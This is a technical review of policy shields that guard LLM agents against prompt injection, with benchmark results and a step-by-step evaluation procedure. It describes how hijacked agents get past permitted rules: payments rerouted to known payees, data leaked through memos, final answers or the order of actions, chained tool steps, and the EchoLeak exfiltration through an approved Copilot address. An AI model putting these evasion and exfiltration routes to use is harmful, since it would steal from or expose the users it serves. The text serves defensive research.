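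A user can also unintentionally let somebody else decide what the agent may do. If a user asks the agent to do the tasks on an online to-do list, Tiffany and colleagues' shield generates rules for those tasks after the agent fetches the list. They argue that this respects the user's intent, because the user delegated the choice of tasks to the list. But anyone who can edit the list can add a task, and the rules will permit it, so an attacker does not need to hijack the agent.

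A better sensor doesn't solve these cases, because the missing fact is what the user wants. For future work, Tiffany and colleagues suggest detecting ambiguous requests and asking the user before generating the policy.

### What a tighter rule costs

Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy faithfully represents what the user intends, and their guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. One could likewise attribute any permitted harm to a badly written policy. Setting these harms aside is reasonable in a proof about enforcement, but in an evaluation it excludes by assumption every harmful behaviour that remains under the shield.

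The objection is right about some cases. Tiffany and colleagues classified the attacks that their generated policies would admit if the attacker fully controlled the agent. On AgentDojo, 1.8% of those attacks got through because the policy was looser than the policy language required. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with realistic office and software tools, the share was 16%. Better drafting would have stopped these attacks. In several of the Toolathlon cases, the policy specified the folder or repository where the agent could write but not the exact file.

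Most of the other admitted attacks, 82.1% of the total on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on the meaning of some text, such as whether a summary was faithful. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker defeats every check that relies on a language model reading untrusted text, so a judge that works some of the time would reduce this group. The remaining 16.1% on AgentDojo were admitted because read-only tools were deliberately left unrestricted. This let the agent look for what it needed, and tighter limits could have broken legitimate tasks.

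A strict enough policy can always empty the residual set, L ∩ H. Schneider observes that a stricter policy never allows a violation that the original excluded, but may also forbid traces that comply with the original. In the limiting case, the policy forbids everything, and L ∩ H is empty because the agent can do nothing.

Short of that limit, the number of false blocks depends on how many legitimate traces look like harmful ones. If the shield can't tell a legitimate trace from a harmful one, any rule that blocks one also blocks the other. Suppose the assistant pays 100 new payees in a year and one of those payments is a theft. A rule against paying new payees stops the theft but also blocks 99 legitimate payments.

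In the refund example, tightening the policy can even block the right refund while still allowing a wrong one. To prevent the five wrong refunds, a policy author might permit a refund of only the most recent of the six payments. If each payment is equally likely to be the one the user meant, this rule blocks the right refund five times out of six, and each time it still allows one wrong refund. Forbidding all refunds prevents the wrong ones but guarantees that the task fails.

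Tiffany and colleagues found similar false blocks in tests without an attacker. One generated rule required the name "London Luxury Hotel", taken from the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Another check rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the bank's records listed it as a one-time payment. On AgentDojo, agents completed only one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with a policy than without one. But they had difficulty recovering from a block. Across the four models tested, 11 of the 20 task runs that included a blocked call failed.

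In Ray's tests, a shield that relied on a language model's judgement interfered more with the agent's work. Over 949 runs, attacks on an agent with no shield succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the agent completed 25.4% of its tasks. A strict shield cut attack success to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell to 18.0%. A more lenient shield blocked 12% of calls, and the agent completed 24.3% of its tasks. Attacks still succeeded 3.2% of the time, and this reduction was too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

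For the refund, asking the user works better than any of these rules. Once the user has picked the $85 payment, the shield can permit that refund and block the other five, as long as the answer reaches the policy by a route the attacker doesn't control. But asking interrupts the user, and a shield that interrupts too often is a problem too. Tiffany and colleagues chose to return blocked calls to the agent because referring them to the user would shift the burden of enforcement onto a person.

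## Testing whether the rules admit an attack

Whether a policy leaves room for an attack depends on its rules and the tools they govern. The result of the usual shield test also depends on the model. Evaluators run an agent behind the shield, plant attacks in the material the agent reads, and count how many succeed. An attack succeeds only if the model proposes the harmful actions and the shield lets them through.

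### Two factors in one number

For an attack that needs a single decisive action, the measured rate is a product:

**attack success rate = share of attempts in which the agent proposes the action × share of those proposals that the shield admits**

A low attack success rate can therefore come from a cautious model even when the shield is useless, as with the static attacks that failed against an undefended GPT-5 Mini. *GRAD* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, reports a similar result for an undefended agent running on DeepSeek Flash. The agent received the attacker's text in all 70 attack runs on AgentDojo, but only one attack succeeded.

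*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) measured the two factors separately. It tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 13 tasks, some involving industrial equipment, with 156 attack episodes for each combination of model and defence. The simplest shield was a list of allowed tools, and two others also checked the arguments of each call. The strictest allowed only what the user's task needed and restricted where confidential data could go. The last row of the table adds two model-focused defences that mark untrusted text and try to detect injections.

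| Defence | 1.5B model: proposed | 1.5B model: carried out | 7B model: proposed | 7B model: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Tool allowlist | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound permissions | 64% | 1% | 84% | 8% |
| Task-bound permissions, marking and detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

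With the detector in place, the 7B model never proposed the attacker's action, so those 156 episodes don't show whether the rules would have blocked it. In a simulation where the agent always obeyed the attacker, the strictest shield failed in 23.1% of episodes, with or without the marking and the detector.

Even the second factor depends partly on the model. The strictest shield let through 2 attacks when the agent ran on the smaller model and 12 when it ran on the larger one. All of them used the same gap in the rules and came from a single task, in which the attacker wants the agent to write a false report about pressure.

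Simple and hardened argument checks look equally good in the table because the attacks were fixed and the models barely varied the arguments. When a simulated attacker could vary the arguments over 25 attempts, the simple checks failed in 84.6% of attack campaigns and the hardened ones in 30.8%.

Adaptive attacks can also raise the first factor while the rules stay the same. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 blog post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that the attack success rate against one agent in AgentDojo's office environment rose from 11% to 81% once testers wrote attacks for the agent's model.

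### Assuming a hijacked agent

An evaluator can remove the model's resistance from the test by assuming that the attacker has already hijacked the agent and chooses every action it proposes. For each attacker goal g, let H_g be the set of traces that achieve g. The evaluator then checks whether L ∩ H_g is nonempty, that is, whether the shield permits at least one trace that achieves the goal, instead of measuring how often attacks succeed.

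The assumption also covers harm without an attacker. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) assumes the agent can propose any call it can express, whether because of an attack, a model failure or the ordinary pursuit of a task.

This test leaves out the model's own resistance to injections, which does protect users, since many models resist most injections. A developer can measure that resistance in a separate test and repeat that test whenever the model changes. The result for the rules stays valid until somebody changes the policy, the shield or the tools.

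### The Sapien test, step by step

Tiffany and colleagues, at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, used this assumption to test their shield Sapien and the policies it generates for each task. They first built a set of attack instances, each with a user's task, an environment such as a mailbox or bank account, an attacker's goal, and a program that checks whether a trace achieves the goal.

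AgentDojo already has attacker goals, and Tiffany and colleagues paired each one with every user task in the same environment, which gave 949 instances. They kept even the pairs in which the user's task never reads anything the attacker controls, because they assume the agent is compromised, regardless of how it happened.

Toolathlon has no attacker goals, so the researchers wrote one or two for each of its 108 tasks, 212 in all. In one task, the user wants a walking route across a campus saved to a file, and the attacker wants the route to lead through dangerous construction zones.

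Next they decided which language-model calls to trust. They trusted the call that writes the initial policy, because it receives only the user's request and the tool documentation. They also trusted the calls that extend the policy during a task, for example when a user delegates work to a to-do list, as long as the attacker has not influenced the text those calls receive.

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the tools work as documented and that nothing can bypass the shield. They assumed the worst about everything else. The agent can propose any action, and every model that judges the meaning of a text returns the answer the attacker needs. If attacker-controlled text reaches a call that extends the policy, the extension permits every tool.

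They then classified each instance with three automated checks, followed by manual review:

1. **Required tools.** Tiffany and colleagues had noted by hand which tools each goal needs. If the policy forbids one of those tools completely, the attack counts as blocked.
2. **Replay.** AgentDojo supplies a sequence of actions that achieves each goal. If the policy admits that sequence, the attack counts as successful. Toolathlon has no such sequences for the goals that Tiffany and colleagues wrote.
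3. **Adversarial search.** A second agent, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, receives the policy and the goal and looks for a permitted way to achieve it. If it finds one, the attack counts as successful.
4. **Manual adjudication.** People decide whatever the automated checks leave open, under the same assumptions about trust.

The campus route would pass these checks quickly. The user's task requires the agent to write a file, so the policy cannot forbid the tool that the attack needs. The policy can fix the file's name, but a judge has to decide whether the route inside it is safe, and the test assumes that the attacker fools the judge. The searching agent only has to write the dangerous route to the permitted file.

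### What the policies blocked

Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with a tool allowlist, also written by a language model for each task. The model named in each row below wrote that row's policies. The agent proposes whatever the attacker wants in every row, so differences between the models reflect how well they write policies rather than how well they resist attacks.

| Attack instances | Model that wrote the policies | Allowlist blocked | Sapien blocked |
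|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% |
| AgentDojo, 949 | Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% |
| AgentDojo, 949 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% |
| AgentDojo, 949 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| Toolathlon, all 212 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, sample of 40 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Toolathlon, sample of 40 | Claude Opus 5 | 22.5% | 85.0% |
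| Toolathlon, sample of 40 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Toolathlon, sample of 40 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0% | 77.5% |

The sample covers only 20 tasks, and each instance changes the result by 2.5 percentage points, so the models' ranking on it means little.

In tests without an attacker, the allowlist made agents fail at most two more of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and Sapien made them fail up to five more. On the full Toolathlon suite, Sapien's success rate was within 4% of the rate with no policy. On the 20-task sample, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 of 80 with no policy.

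The allowlist, whose rules are coarser, usually did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon. An allowlist has to permit or withhold a tool for the whole task, so the model writing it often withheld sensitive tools. In a similar AgentDojo case, the user asked the agent to carry out an emailed to-do list that called for a reply. The allowlist forbade sending email and the task failed, while Sapien allowed email only to the list's sender.

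The effect on running time was larger. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy, and writing the policy alone took 148 seconds.

The percentages in the table correspond to 223 admitted attacks on AgentDojo across the four models. Tiffany and colleagues classified more than four-fifths of the admitted attacks on each benchmark as depending on the meaning of some text. The rest got through because policies were loosely written or, on AgentDojo only, left read-only tools unrestricted.

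Attacks that depend on meaning usually work through text the agent produces, such as the body of a message or the contents of a file. In the others, the user told the agent to follow instructions from a source the attacker controlled. One of the attacks through read-only tools aims only to make the agent visit a web address the attacker chose.

The loosely written policies contain ordinary drafting mistakes. One specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but did not restrict the new recipient. Another misspelled an argument's name, which left the real argument unrestricted. Tiffany and colleagues note that comparing the policy with the tool's specification would have caught the misspelling.

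Fixing every drafting mistake on AgentDojo would have stopped about four of the 223 attacks. On Toolathlon, if such mistakes account for 16% of the admitted attacks on the full suite, fixing them would have stopped 12 of the 75 admitted attacks and raised the blocked share from 64.6% to about 70%. Almost all the other admitted attacks on Toolathlon would still succeed against a perfectly drafted policy if the attacker can fool its judges.

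### Why the two benchmarks differ

The allowlist's results explain most of the gap between the benchmarks. An allowlist can block an attack only if the attack needs a tool that the user's task does not. AgentDojo has many such cases because it pairs every user task with every attacker goal. For example, summarizing messages does not require the tool that a thief would use. The allowlist blocks about 85% of the AgentDojo attacks without checking arguments, the order of calls or earlier results.

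Because the Toolathlon goals use the task's own tools and data, that easy protection mostly disappears. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which generates tests for shields, applies the same principle more strictly. Every violating action in its benchmark uses a permitted tool, so a shield has to examine the arguments, the resources or the state of the environment to catch it. These actions still break the policy, so they test whether the shield misjudges actions, rather than whether the policy permits harm.

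Sapien admitted about half as many attacks as the allowlist on both benchmarks. With policies written by Gemini 3.8 Flash, the allowlist admitted 13.6% of attacks on AgentDojo and Sapien admitted 6.6%. On the full Toolathlon suite, the allowlist admitted 67.6% and Sapien admitted 35.4%. Both rates were higher on Toolathlon because its attack goals are harder to block.

A developer therefore cannot assume that the 93% to 95% figure will hold in another deployment. The Toolathlon result is probably the better guide for an assistant whose users routinely need email, payments and file editing in the same task.

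### What each outcome proves

A single permitted trace that passes the goal's success check, called a witness, proves that L ∩ H_g is not empty. Anyone who doubts a witness can submit its actions to the shield and see whether the shield permits them.

A witness has to use tool results that could really occur. If it gets through only because the test assumes that a judge gives the wrong answer, it proves that the other rules don't stop the attack. To work in practice, the attack would still have to fool that judge.

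If the policy forbids a tool that the attacker's goal requires, the goal is unreachable. This exclusion covers every trace, including those that nobody thought of. However, a person decides which tools are necessary, and can be wrong. For example, if the goal is to get a private file to a stranger, forbidding email is not enough when the agent can also share the file through a link. When Aljumaily and colleagues checked their logs by hand, they found a few attempts at the attacker's goal through a tool they had not expected.

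A failed replay shows only that one route is closed. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) demonstrates this on 16 legitimate tasks by disabling the main route to each goal. The recorded solution then failed in all 16 cases, but an exhaustive search found that every goal was still reachable. An attacker's goal can likewise remain reachable when a policy blocks the best-known method of achieving it.

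A language model's failure to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists, because the model may have missed a route. An exhaustive search can prove that a goal is unreachable, but only if it covers everything that could happen. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a policy language for agents, states that for its own bounded analysis, the models of tool outputs and human reviewers' actions must include every execution that the conclusion concerns. A tool can return text that an attacker wrote, and a compromised directory can return the wrong address even while the shield follows its rules correctly.

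Sapien's design makes an exhaustive search difficult because its policies can contain arbitrary Python functions, which the shield runs on actual values as each action arrives. These functions let Sapien express tighter rules, but they also make it harder to prove what the rules exclude. Other policy languages restrict such conditions to simple comparisons so that an algorithm can analyse the policy in advance.

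People therefore judged the cases that the searching agent failed to solve. Tiffany and colleagues do not report how many instances each check settled, so the 64.6% for Toolathlon combines exclusions with human judgements that no route exists, in unknown proportions. If people overlooked routes, the true share of blocked attacks is lower. Assuming that every judge fails has the opposite effect and lowers the figure, because a judge that sometimes works would stop some of the admitted attacks.

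The starting environment also limits these results, since each instance fixes what is in the mailbox or the bank account. Suppose a policy allows payments only to people in the user's transaction history. If the attacker is not in it, the test finds no permitted theft, but the attacker could get into it by sending the user one dollar. When an attack is ruled out only because of the data in the environment, that result may not hold once the data changes. It usually still holds if the attack is ruled out because the agent lacks a necessary tool.

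### Problems with counting goals

Tiffany and colleagues wrote the Toolathlon goals themselves, so the percentage blocked depends on their choices. If they had added one goal per task that needed an unrelated, forbidden tool, the policies would have blocked all 108 additions, and the blocked share would have risen from 64.6% to about 77% without any change to the shield. Their actual choices do not seem to have inflated the score, since they chose goals that use the task's own tools, and the shield scored much lower than on AgentDojo.

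A single attack goal, making the agent output a particular sentence, accounts for 36% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo. Sapien cannot block this attack because the agent's final answer involves no tool. The goal contributes about 80 of the 223 admitted attacks, or about 20 for each model. Excluding it would raise the overall share of attacks blocked on AgentDojo from 94.1% to about 96.2%. Whether to exclude it depends on the deployment, because a false sentence is harmless in some settings and dangerous in others, such as medical advice.

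The 949 AgentDojo instances also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. They come from 97 tasks, so each model wrote 97 policies, and one loose policy can admit several attacks. *GRAD* warns that multiple attack configurations within one user task are not independent tasks. The instances are also unevenly spread. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, reports that 560 are in the office environment and only 144 in banking. A shield could therefore protect money poorly and still get a high average by protecting documents well.

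The most serious problem is that every goal counts equally. CAISI gives an example of five attacks with an average success rate of 57%. One sends a harmless email to an untrusted recipient, while another runs a malicious program on the user's computer, so the average doesn't describe either kind of harm.

Aljumaily and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving each action a severity from 0 to 10. Against an agent that always obeys the attacker, their strictest shield failed in 23.1% of simulated episodes, but the average severity was only 0.69 because the successful attacks used tools with low scores. However, they assign scores by tool, so writing any file counts as 3, even a false pressure report that an engineer might act on. They acknowledge that an operator may need to rate such content higher. Severity scores improve on a plain count of successful attacks only if they reflect each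 attack's consequences.

### A procedure for other evaluators

An evaluator can apply the hijacked-agent assumption to almost any shield with written or generated rules:

1. **Fix what is under test.** Save the policy, the shield's software, the tool definitions and the starting environment. If a language model writes the policies, generate several for each task, because another run may produce a looser one.
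2. **Choose realistic tasks.** Include requests that leave details to the agent. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets outside content determine the action.
3. **Write the goals before reading the policy.** Someone other than the policy's author should do this. At least some goals should need only the tools that the task itself needs, and each should have a severity based on its consequences.
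4. **Define success by its effect.** Check whether the money arrived or the file changed. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that Agent Security Bench, another benchmark, forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and counted their use as success. When they let the agent choose its own tools, the measured rate fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. An evaluator should also avoid counting attempts that the shield stopped, as Palumbo and colleagues do in a second score for AgentDojo.
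5. **List what the test trusts.** Assume that the attacker controls every proposal. Run the test once with every judge giving the attacker's preferred answer and once with the judges working normally, so that readers can see how much the result depends on them.
6. **Look for exclusions.** For each goal, list every tool that could produce the effect, including indirect ones. Count the goal as unreachable only if the policy closes all of these routes.
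7. **Send known attacks straight to the shield.** This takes the model out of the test. If the shield blocks an attack, vary the amounts, recipients, file names and order of actions before moving on.
8. **Search for other routes.** Give the searcher the goal, the full policy and the shield's current state, and record how many attempts it had. If the policy language is simple enough for an exhaustive search, use one and write down what it assumes about tool results.
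9. **Review the remaining cases by hand.** Ask two people to produce either a permitted trace or a written argument that none exists. If they can do neither, classify the case as unresolved rather than blocked.
10. **Run every witness through the real shield.** Confirm that the harmful effect occurs, and keep the trace so that others can repeat it after the next change to the policy.
11. **Run the legitimate tasks under the same policies.** Count the false blocks and the tasks that fail.

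## Kinds of harm that permitted actions can do

Two attacks that stay within a policy may need different rules to stop them. Tiffany and colleagues grouped the attacks that their policies allowed according to why each policy fell short, for example because of loose drafting. Grouping them by what the policy still allows is more useful to anyone rewriting the policy.

| Kind of harm | What the policy settles | What it leaves open | Example |
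|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The type of action | Whom or what it affects | A payment goes to the wrong account |
| Combination | Each step | What the steps do together | The agent reads a secret, then publishes it in a routine update |
| Leakage through choices | Which actions the agent may take | Which of them it picks | The order of two harmless tasks reveals a diagnosis |
| Omission | What the agent must not do | What it must do | An insurance premium goes unpaid |

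### Wrong targets

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a shield that lets the agent do only what a policy approved. The agent receives a reference number and a short summary of sensitive data, never the data itself. When it proposes an action, such as sending an invoice, a policy engine approves or rejects the complete request, including the recipient. A separate component then carries out exactly the approved request, and rejects it if a hijacked agent has changed the recipient since approval. Ma and Schmid tried 25 ways of tampering with this process, and none worked.

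On AgentDojo, with an agent running on GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded in 31.48% of cases without a defence and 0.64% (4 of 629) with the shield. All four successful attacks used actions that the policy allowed. In three, the attacker had chosen the person or account the action affected, or the policy had not tied the action to its context. In the fourth, the agent made an allowed kind of change to the wrong object in the user's workspace. The shield guaranteed that the action carried out was the one approved, but the policy's rules were too coarse to pick out the right target. Ma and Schmid conclude that the policy needs to specify people and objects more precisely.

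Four cases are too few to show which wrong targets are most common. All four came from the 380 attacks on travel and office tasks, and none from the banking or Slack tasks. The rate could also be higher than 0.64% in other conditions, because the test used one fixed style of attack, which misled the model less than a third of the time.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, give more detail on what happens to the money. A language model extracts their shield's rules from a written policy, and ordinary software then enforces them. For AgentDojo's banking tasks there are three rules:

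- The agent may pay only recipients whom the user has named or who already appear in the account's history.
- It may set a new password only if the user supplied it.
- It may not make a change that the user did not ask for.

Each test paired one user task with one attacker goal. Against an agent running on the open model gemma-4-26B, attacks succeeded in 46.5% of 288 pairs without the shield and in none with it. The agent still tried to follow the attacker's instructions in 122 of the shielded pairs, and the shield blocked it every time.

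In 8 of the 288 pairs, however, the agent made a payment the attacker had requested but sent it to someone in the account's transaction history, usually a friend of the user. These payments totaled $710. AgentDojo scored the attacks as failures because the attacker received nothing, but the user still lost the money. When the agent ran on Llama-3.3-70B, the same thing happened in 11 of 140 pairs, and the payments totaled $41,250. Four of them were for $10,000 each, made during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

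The third rule appears to forbid those payments, since nobody had asked for them, but the shield allows them because it counts any payment to a known payee as requested. The remedy is a rule that ties each payment to a request for that particular payment, whether an evaluator counts this as misjudgement or as permitted harm. Yu and colleagues have not tested such a rule.

The tests also could not cover an attacker who becomes a known payee by first sending the user money, because AgentDojo's attacks can edit the text of existing records but cannot create new ones.

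Permitted actions can also delete emails and files. In 9 of 560 pairs on office tasks, the shield stopped the Llama agent from sending the user's data to the attacker, so the attacker's goal failed, but it allowed deletions that the attacks had also ordered. The agent deleted 37 emails across eight of these pairs and files in two. For emails, the shield checked only that the user had asked for some change, not which one. For files, it checked that the user had mentioned the file's number, but it wrongly counted the numbers in a user's numbered list as file numbers.

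A permitted action can send the wrong contents to the right target. In one travel task, the user asked the agent to email an address, and the agent sent the user's passport and credit card numbers there. The policy allowed this because it forbids sending such details only when the user has not named the address. No rule based on the recipient could have distinguished this email from the one the user wanted.

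### Reported attacks and executed attacks

Yu and colleagues report two attack success rates. The reported rate counts every pair that AgentDojo's scoring marks as a successful attack, while the executed rate counts only the marked pairs in which a malicious action ran. The two rates differ considerably for the Llama agent behind the shield. The last column of the table adds the payments and deletions described above, which neither rate counts.

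| Tasks | Pairs | Reported | Executed | Other attacker-ordered actions that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 140 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Payments to known payees in 7.9% of pairs |
| Slack | 105 | 10.5% | 0.0% | None reported |
| Travel | 140 | 5.7% | 1.4% | None reported |
| Office | 560 | 0.4% | 0.0% | Deletions in 1.6% of pairs |

All 11 marked Slack pairs had the same attacker goal, which involved inviting an outsider to the workspace. For that goal, AgentDojo checks the actions the agent attempted, not what happened to the workspace. The shield blocked all the malicious actions, and the outsider never got in. In the two marked office pairs, the conversation grew too long for the model while the shield was blocking its attempts, and AgentDojo counts a run that ends this way as a successful attack.

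Six of the eight marked travel pairs involved no action, because the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a place to visit. The malicious actions that ran in the other two pairs were the email with the passport details and the creation of a calendar event that the user had not requested.

Across all 945 pairs, AgentDojo marked 21 attacks as successful, but actions ordered by the attacker ran in only 2 of those pairs. Such actions also ran in 20 pairs that AgentDojo marked as failures, bringing the total to 22. The totals of 21 and 22 are almost the same, but only 2 pairs are counted in both. An evaluator who corrected the false alarms without looking for missed harm would have concluded that the shield let through 2 harmful attacks instead of 22.

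### The price of fixing the target

Yu and colleagues' rules for the other three sets of tasks mostly require the user to have named the target of each change. When there was no attack, the gemma agent completed 90.5% of the Slack tasks without the shield and 14.3% with it. Its completion rate on office tasks fell from 87.5% to 65.0%. The smaller drops on banking and travel tasks, 8.3 and 5.0 percentage points, could be due to chance.

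Slack did so badly because its tasks often ask the agent to find something and act on it, such as summarising an article that a colleague posted. The user has not given the article's address, and the rule treats a web address from a colleague's message the same as one from an attacker's. Naming targets in advance therefore works well for payments to known people but badly for an assistant whose job is to act on what it reads.

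### Combinations of permitted steps

A policy can correctly specify the target of each action and still allow harm from several actions together. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows maintenance instructions to read a "deployment check" value from a local file and put it into a DNS record, an entry in the internet's public directory of names. Both steps are routine, but the value is actually the server's credential, and whoever controls the domain can now read it.

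Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, cite a test of 20 agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. (This is Chris Schneider of Microsoft AI, not the author of *Enforceable Security Policies*.)

Routine steps may also give the model less reason to refuse. Zhang and colleagues tested agents without their shield on two batches of attacks, one whose text made the harmful purpose visible and one that used ordinary workplace wording. When the purpose was visible, agents carried out the attack in 26.1% of 46 runs and refused in 52.2%. With workplace wording, they carried it out in 44.2% of 52 runs and refused in 17.3%. The two batches used different scenarios and methods of judging the outcome, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

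To catch harmful combinations of permitted actions, a shield has to connect what the agent read earlier with what it is about to send. AGATE does this by matching text, recording short fragments of what the agent reads along with their source. When the agent tries to send something across a protected boundary, the shield looks for those fragments and checks whether data from that source may go to that destination. It could therefore block the DNS update even if the policy allows both tools. Zhang and colleagues inferred this from the design and did not run the attack against the shield.

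The shield was tested on 12 scenarios involving business tools. When the policy broadly allowed 22 tools, checks on data and file paths produced 23 of the shield's 28 blocks, and permission checks produced the other five. One attack can cause several blocks, so these figures don't show how many attacks the shield prevented.

Matching text to its source fails when the text changes. In one scenario, the agent was to delete emails permanently only if the user had authorised it, and a planted file falsely claimed that the user had. The shield blocked one attempt because of where its data came from. The agent then rewrote the arguments, and a later request to the simulated deletion tool went through. Translation and inference also defeat matching. For example, an agent that reads a salary list can report who earns the most without copying any of the figures.

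Matching also causes false blocks, because legitimate work reuses text too. The shield blocked at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight blocks, five stopped legitimate reuse, two came from confusing files with similar names, and one correctly applied the configured rule. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed as a result.

Schneider and colleagues avoid matching text by tracking how sensitive the whole session has become. Every tool and document has one of four labels: public, internal, confidential or restricted. If C is the highest label the session has reached and the agent opens a document with label D, the update is:

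**new session label = max(C, D)**

The label can only rise. An agent may look up confidential salary data, but if it then tries to upload anything to an outside service, the shield blocks the upload and ends the session. Rewording or translating the data makes no difference, because the shield does not inspect the text.

The shield also checks each combination of tools before work starts. In its stricter default mode, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data that any of the others handles. The looser mode drops this requirement but still keeps sensitive data away from tools that send information outside. Schneider and colleagues tested every combination of 16 tool policies:

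| Combination | Number | Blocked in strict mode | Blocked in loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Three policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These are shares of possible combinations, not of attacks or of tasks that users want done, and they depend on how the policies are labelled. Still, under these labels the email policy is incompatible with all 15 others in both modes, so an assistant could not read a file and then email somebody about it. The rule against sending any message after reading a file involves the same trade-off.

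Checking tools in pairs is not enough either. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Any two share a zone, but no zone allows all three. Schneider and colleagues therefore check the full set.

Session labels work only if someone has labelled each document correctly, and they track only secrecy. In another of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, the agent merges a record of events containing a forged approval into its own history. No secret data leaks, but a later task may rely on the approval. Without the shield, agents on both platforms tested tried to write the forged approval into the history. Stopping this requires tracking whether the source is trustworthy as well as whether the data is sensitive.

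Ideally, a shield would reach the same verdict no matter how an attacker split a harmful effect into steps. Zhang and colleagues call this decomposition invariance. They treat it as a research goal, and their experiments don't show that AGATE achieves it.

### Leakage through permitted choices

An agent can also reveal information without sending any of it as text. If a policy allows the agent to do its work in any of eight orders, and an outsider can see which order it picks, the choice can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Five such choices can carry 15 bits, enough to reveal a four-digit PIN, which takes about 13.3 bits because there are 10,000 possibilities. Similarly, if the agent can pay any whole-dollar amount up to $1,000, its choice of amount can convey almost ten bits to the payee.

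The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), the US Department of Defense's standard for grading secure computers, called a hidden route of this kind a covert channel. For the higher grades, developers had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate at which each could carry data. The guidance treated more than 100 bits per second as high, because that was roughly the speed of an older computer terminal, and less than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also advised that, where possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that could exceed one bit in ten seconds.

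The guidance tolerated slow channels because removing them could be expensive and could slow the computer down for legitimate users. The same reasoning applies to a shield, because forcing every task into one fixed order would block many sensible ways of working. Stating the rate of the remaining leak lets the operator decide whether it matters.

However, the old thresholds are a poor guide to what an agent's operator should accept. Suppose a hijacked agent leaks information by choosing among eight orders once a minute. That rate, 0.05 bits per second, would have been acceptable under the 1985 guidance, without any requirement to record it, yet it is enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key in 43 minutes. An operator protecting short secrets needs to know both the rate and the total number of bits that can leak before the secret changes.

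Free text is a much larger channel. A payment memo of 100 characters, each chosen from 64 symbols, can carry 600 bits. Yu and colleagues' shield blocked an attempt to send the user's data in a memo, but only because the recipient was unknown. They acknowledge that the same memo would pass if sent to a known payee.

The agent's final answer is also free text, and users need it. Ma and Schmid tested their shield on 496 attacks from AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks in systems where several agents work together. Private data leaked in 93.95% of the attacks without a defence and in 3.23%, or 16 attacks, with the shield. Fifteen of those 16 leaks were in the final answer, which the policy allowed the agent to give, and one was in a message between agents. Ma and Schmid do not claim that all 15 had the same cause.

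Their shield also releases some data on purpose, since an agent that saw only reference numbers could not plan. Its summaries keep at most eight fields or items from each group of data and cut each text field at 512 characters. A simple record with no nested groups can therefore release up to about 4,096 characters. A secret key would easily fit within that limit, but the limit is explicit and an evaluator can check what falls within it.

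### An allowed address in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, the Copilot vulnerability mentioned at the start, shows how data could leave a widely used product through an address on its approved list. The page that displayed Copilot's answers could load images only from approved addresses, but the address in an image request could contain private data. The approved list included some of Microsoft's own services, and researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that one of them would forward these requests to an outside address. The rule restricted where the page could send a request, but not what the request could contain or where the approved service could forward it.

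Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. Aim Labs published its findings in June. Microsoft said that it knew of no customers who had been affected, so EchoLeak is evidence that the approved list left a way to steal data, but not that anyone used it.

### Omission and denial of service

A hijacked agent can also cause harm by failing to act. If an attacker's text makes an assistant skip this month's insurance premium, the user may lose cover, and the shield has no action to block. A stricter policy cannot prevent this, because a blocking shield can only enforce policies that let the agent stop at any point. If the agent has broken no rule so far, it still complies with the policy when it does nothing more.

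A shield for a controller can enforce deadlines that a shield around an agent usually cannot. A traffic-light controller must produce an output at every moment, and its shield can replace that output. The shield could therefore enforce a rule that no road stays red for more than two minutes by changing the light itself. A shield around an agent usually just waits for the agent to propose its next action, which may never happen.

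A low attack success rate can hide the harm of unfinished tasks. Ma and Schmid compared their shield, SecureClaw, with another called Faramesh on Agent Security Bench. Neither let any of the 2,000 attacks succeed, but agents under attack completed 88.90% of their tasks with SecureClaw and only 3.70% with Faramesh.

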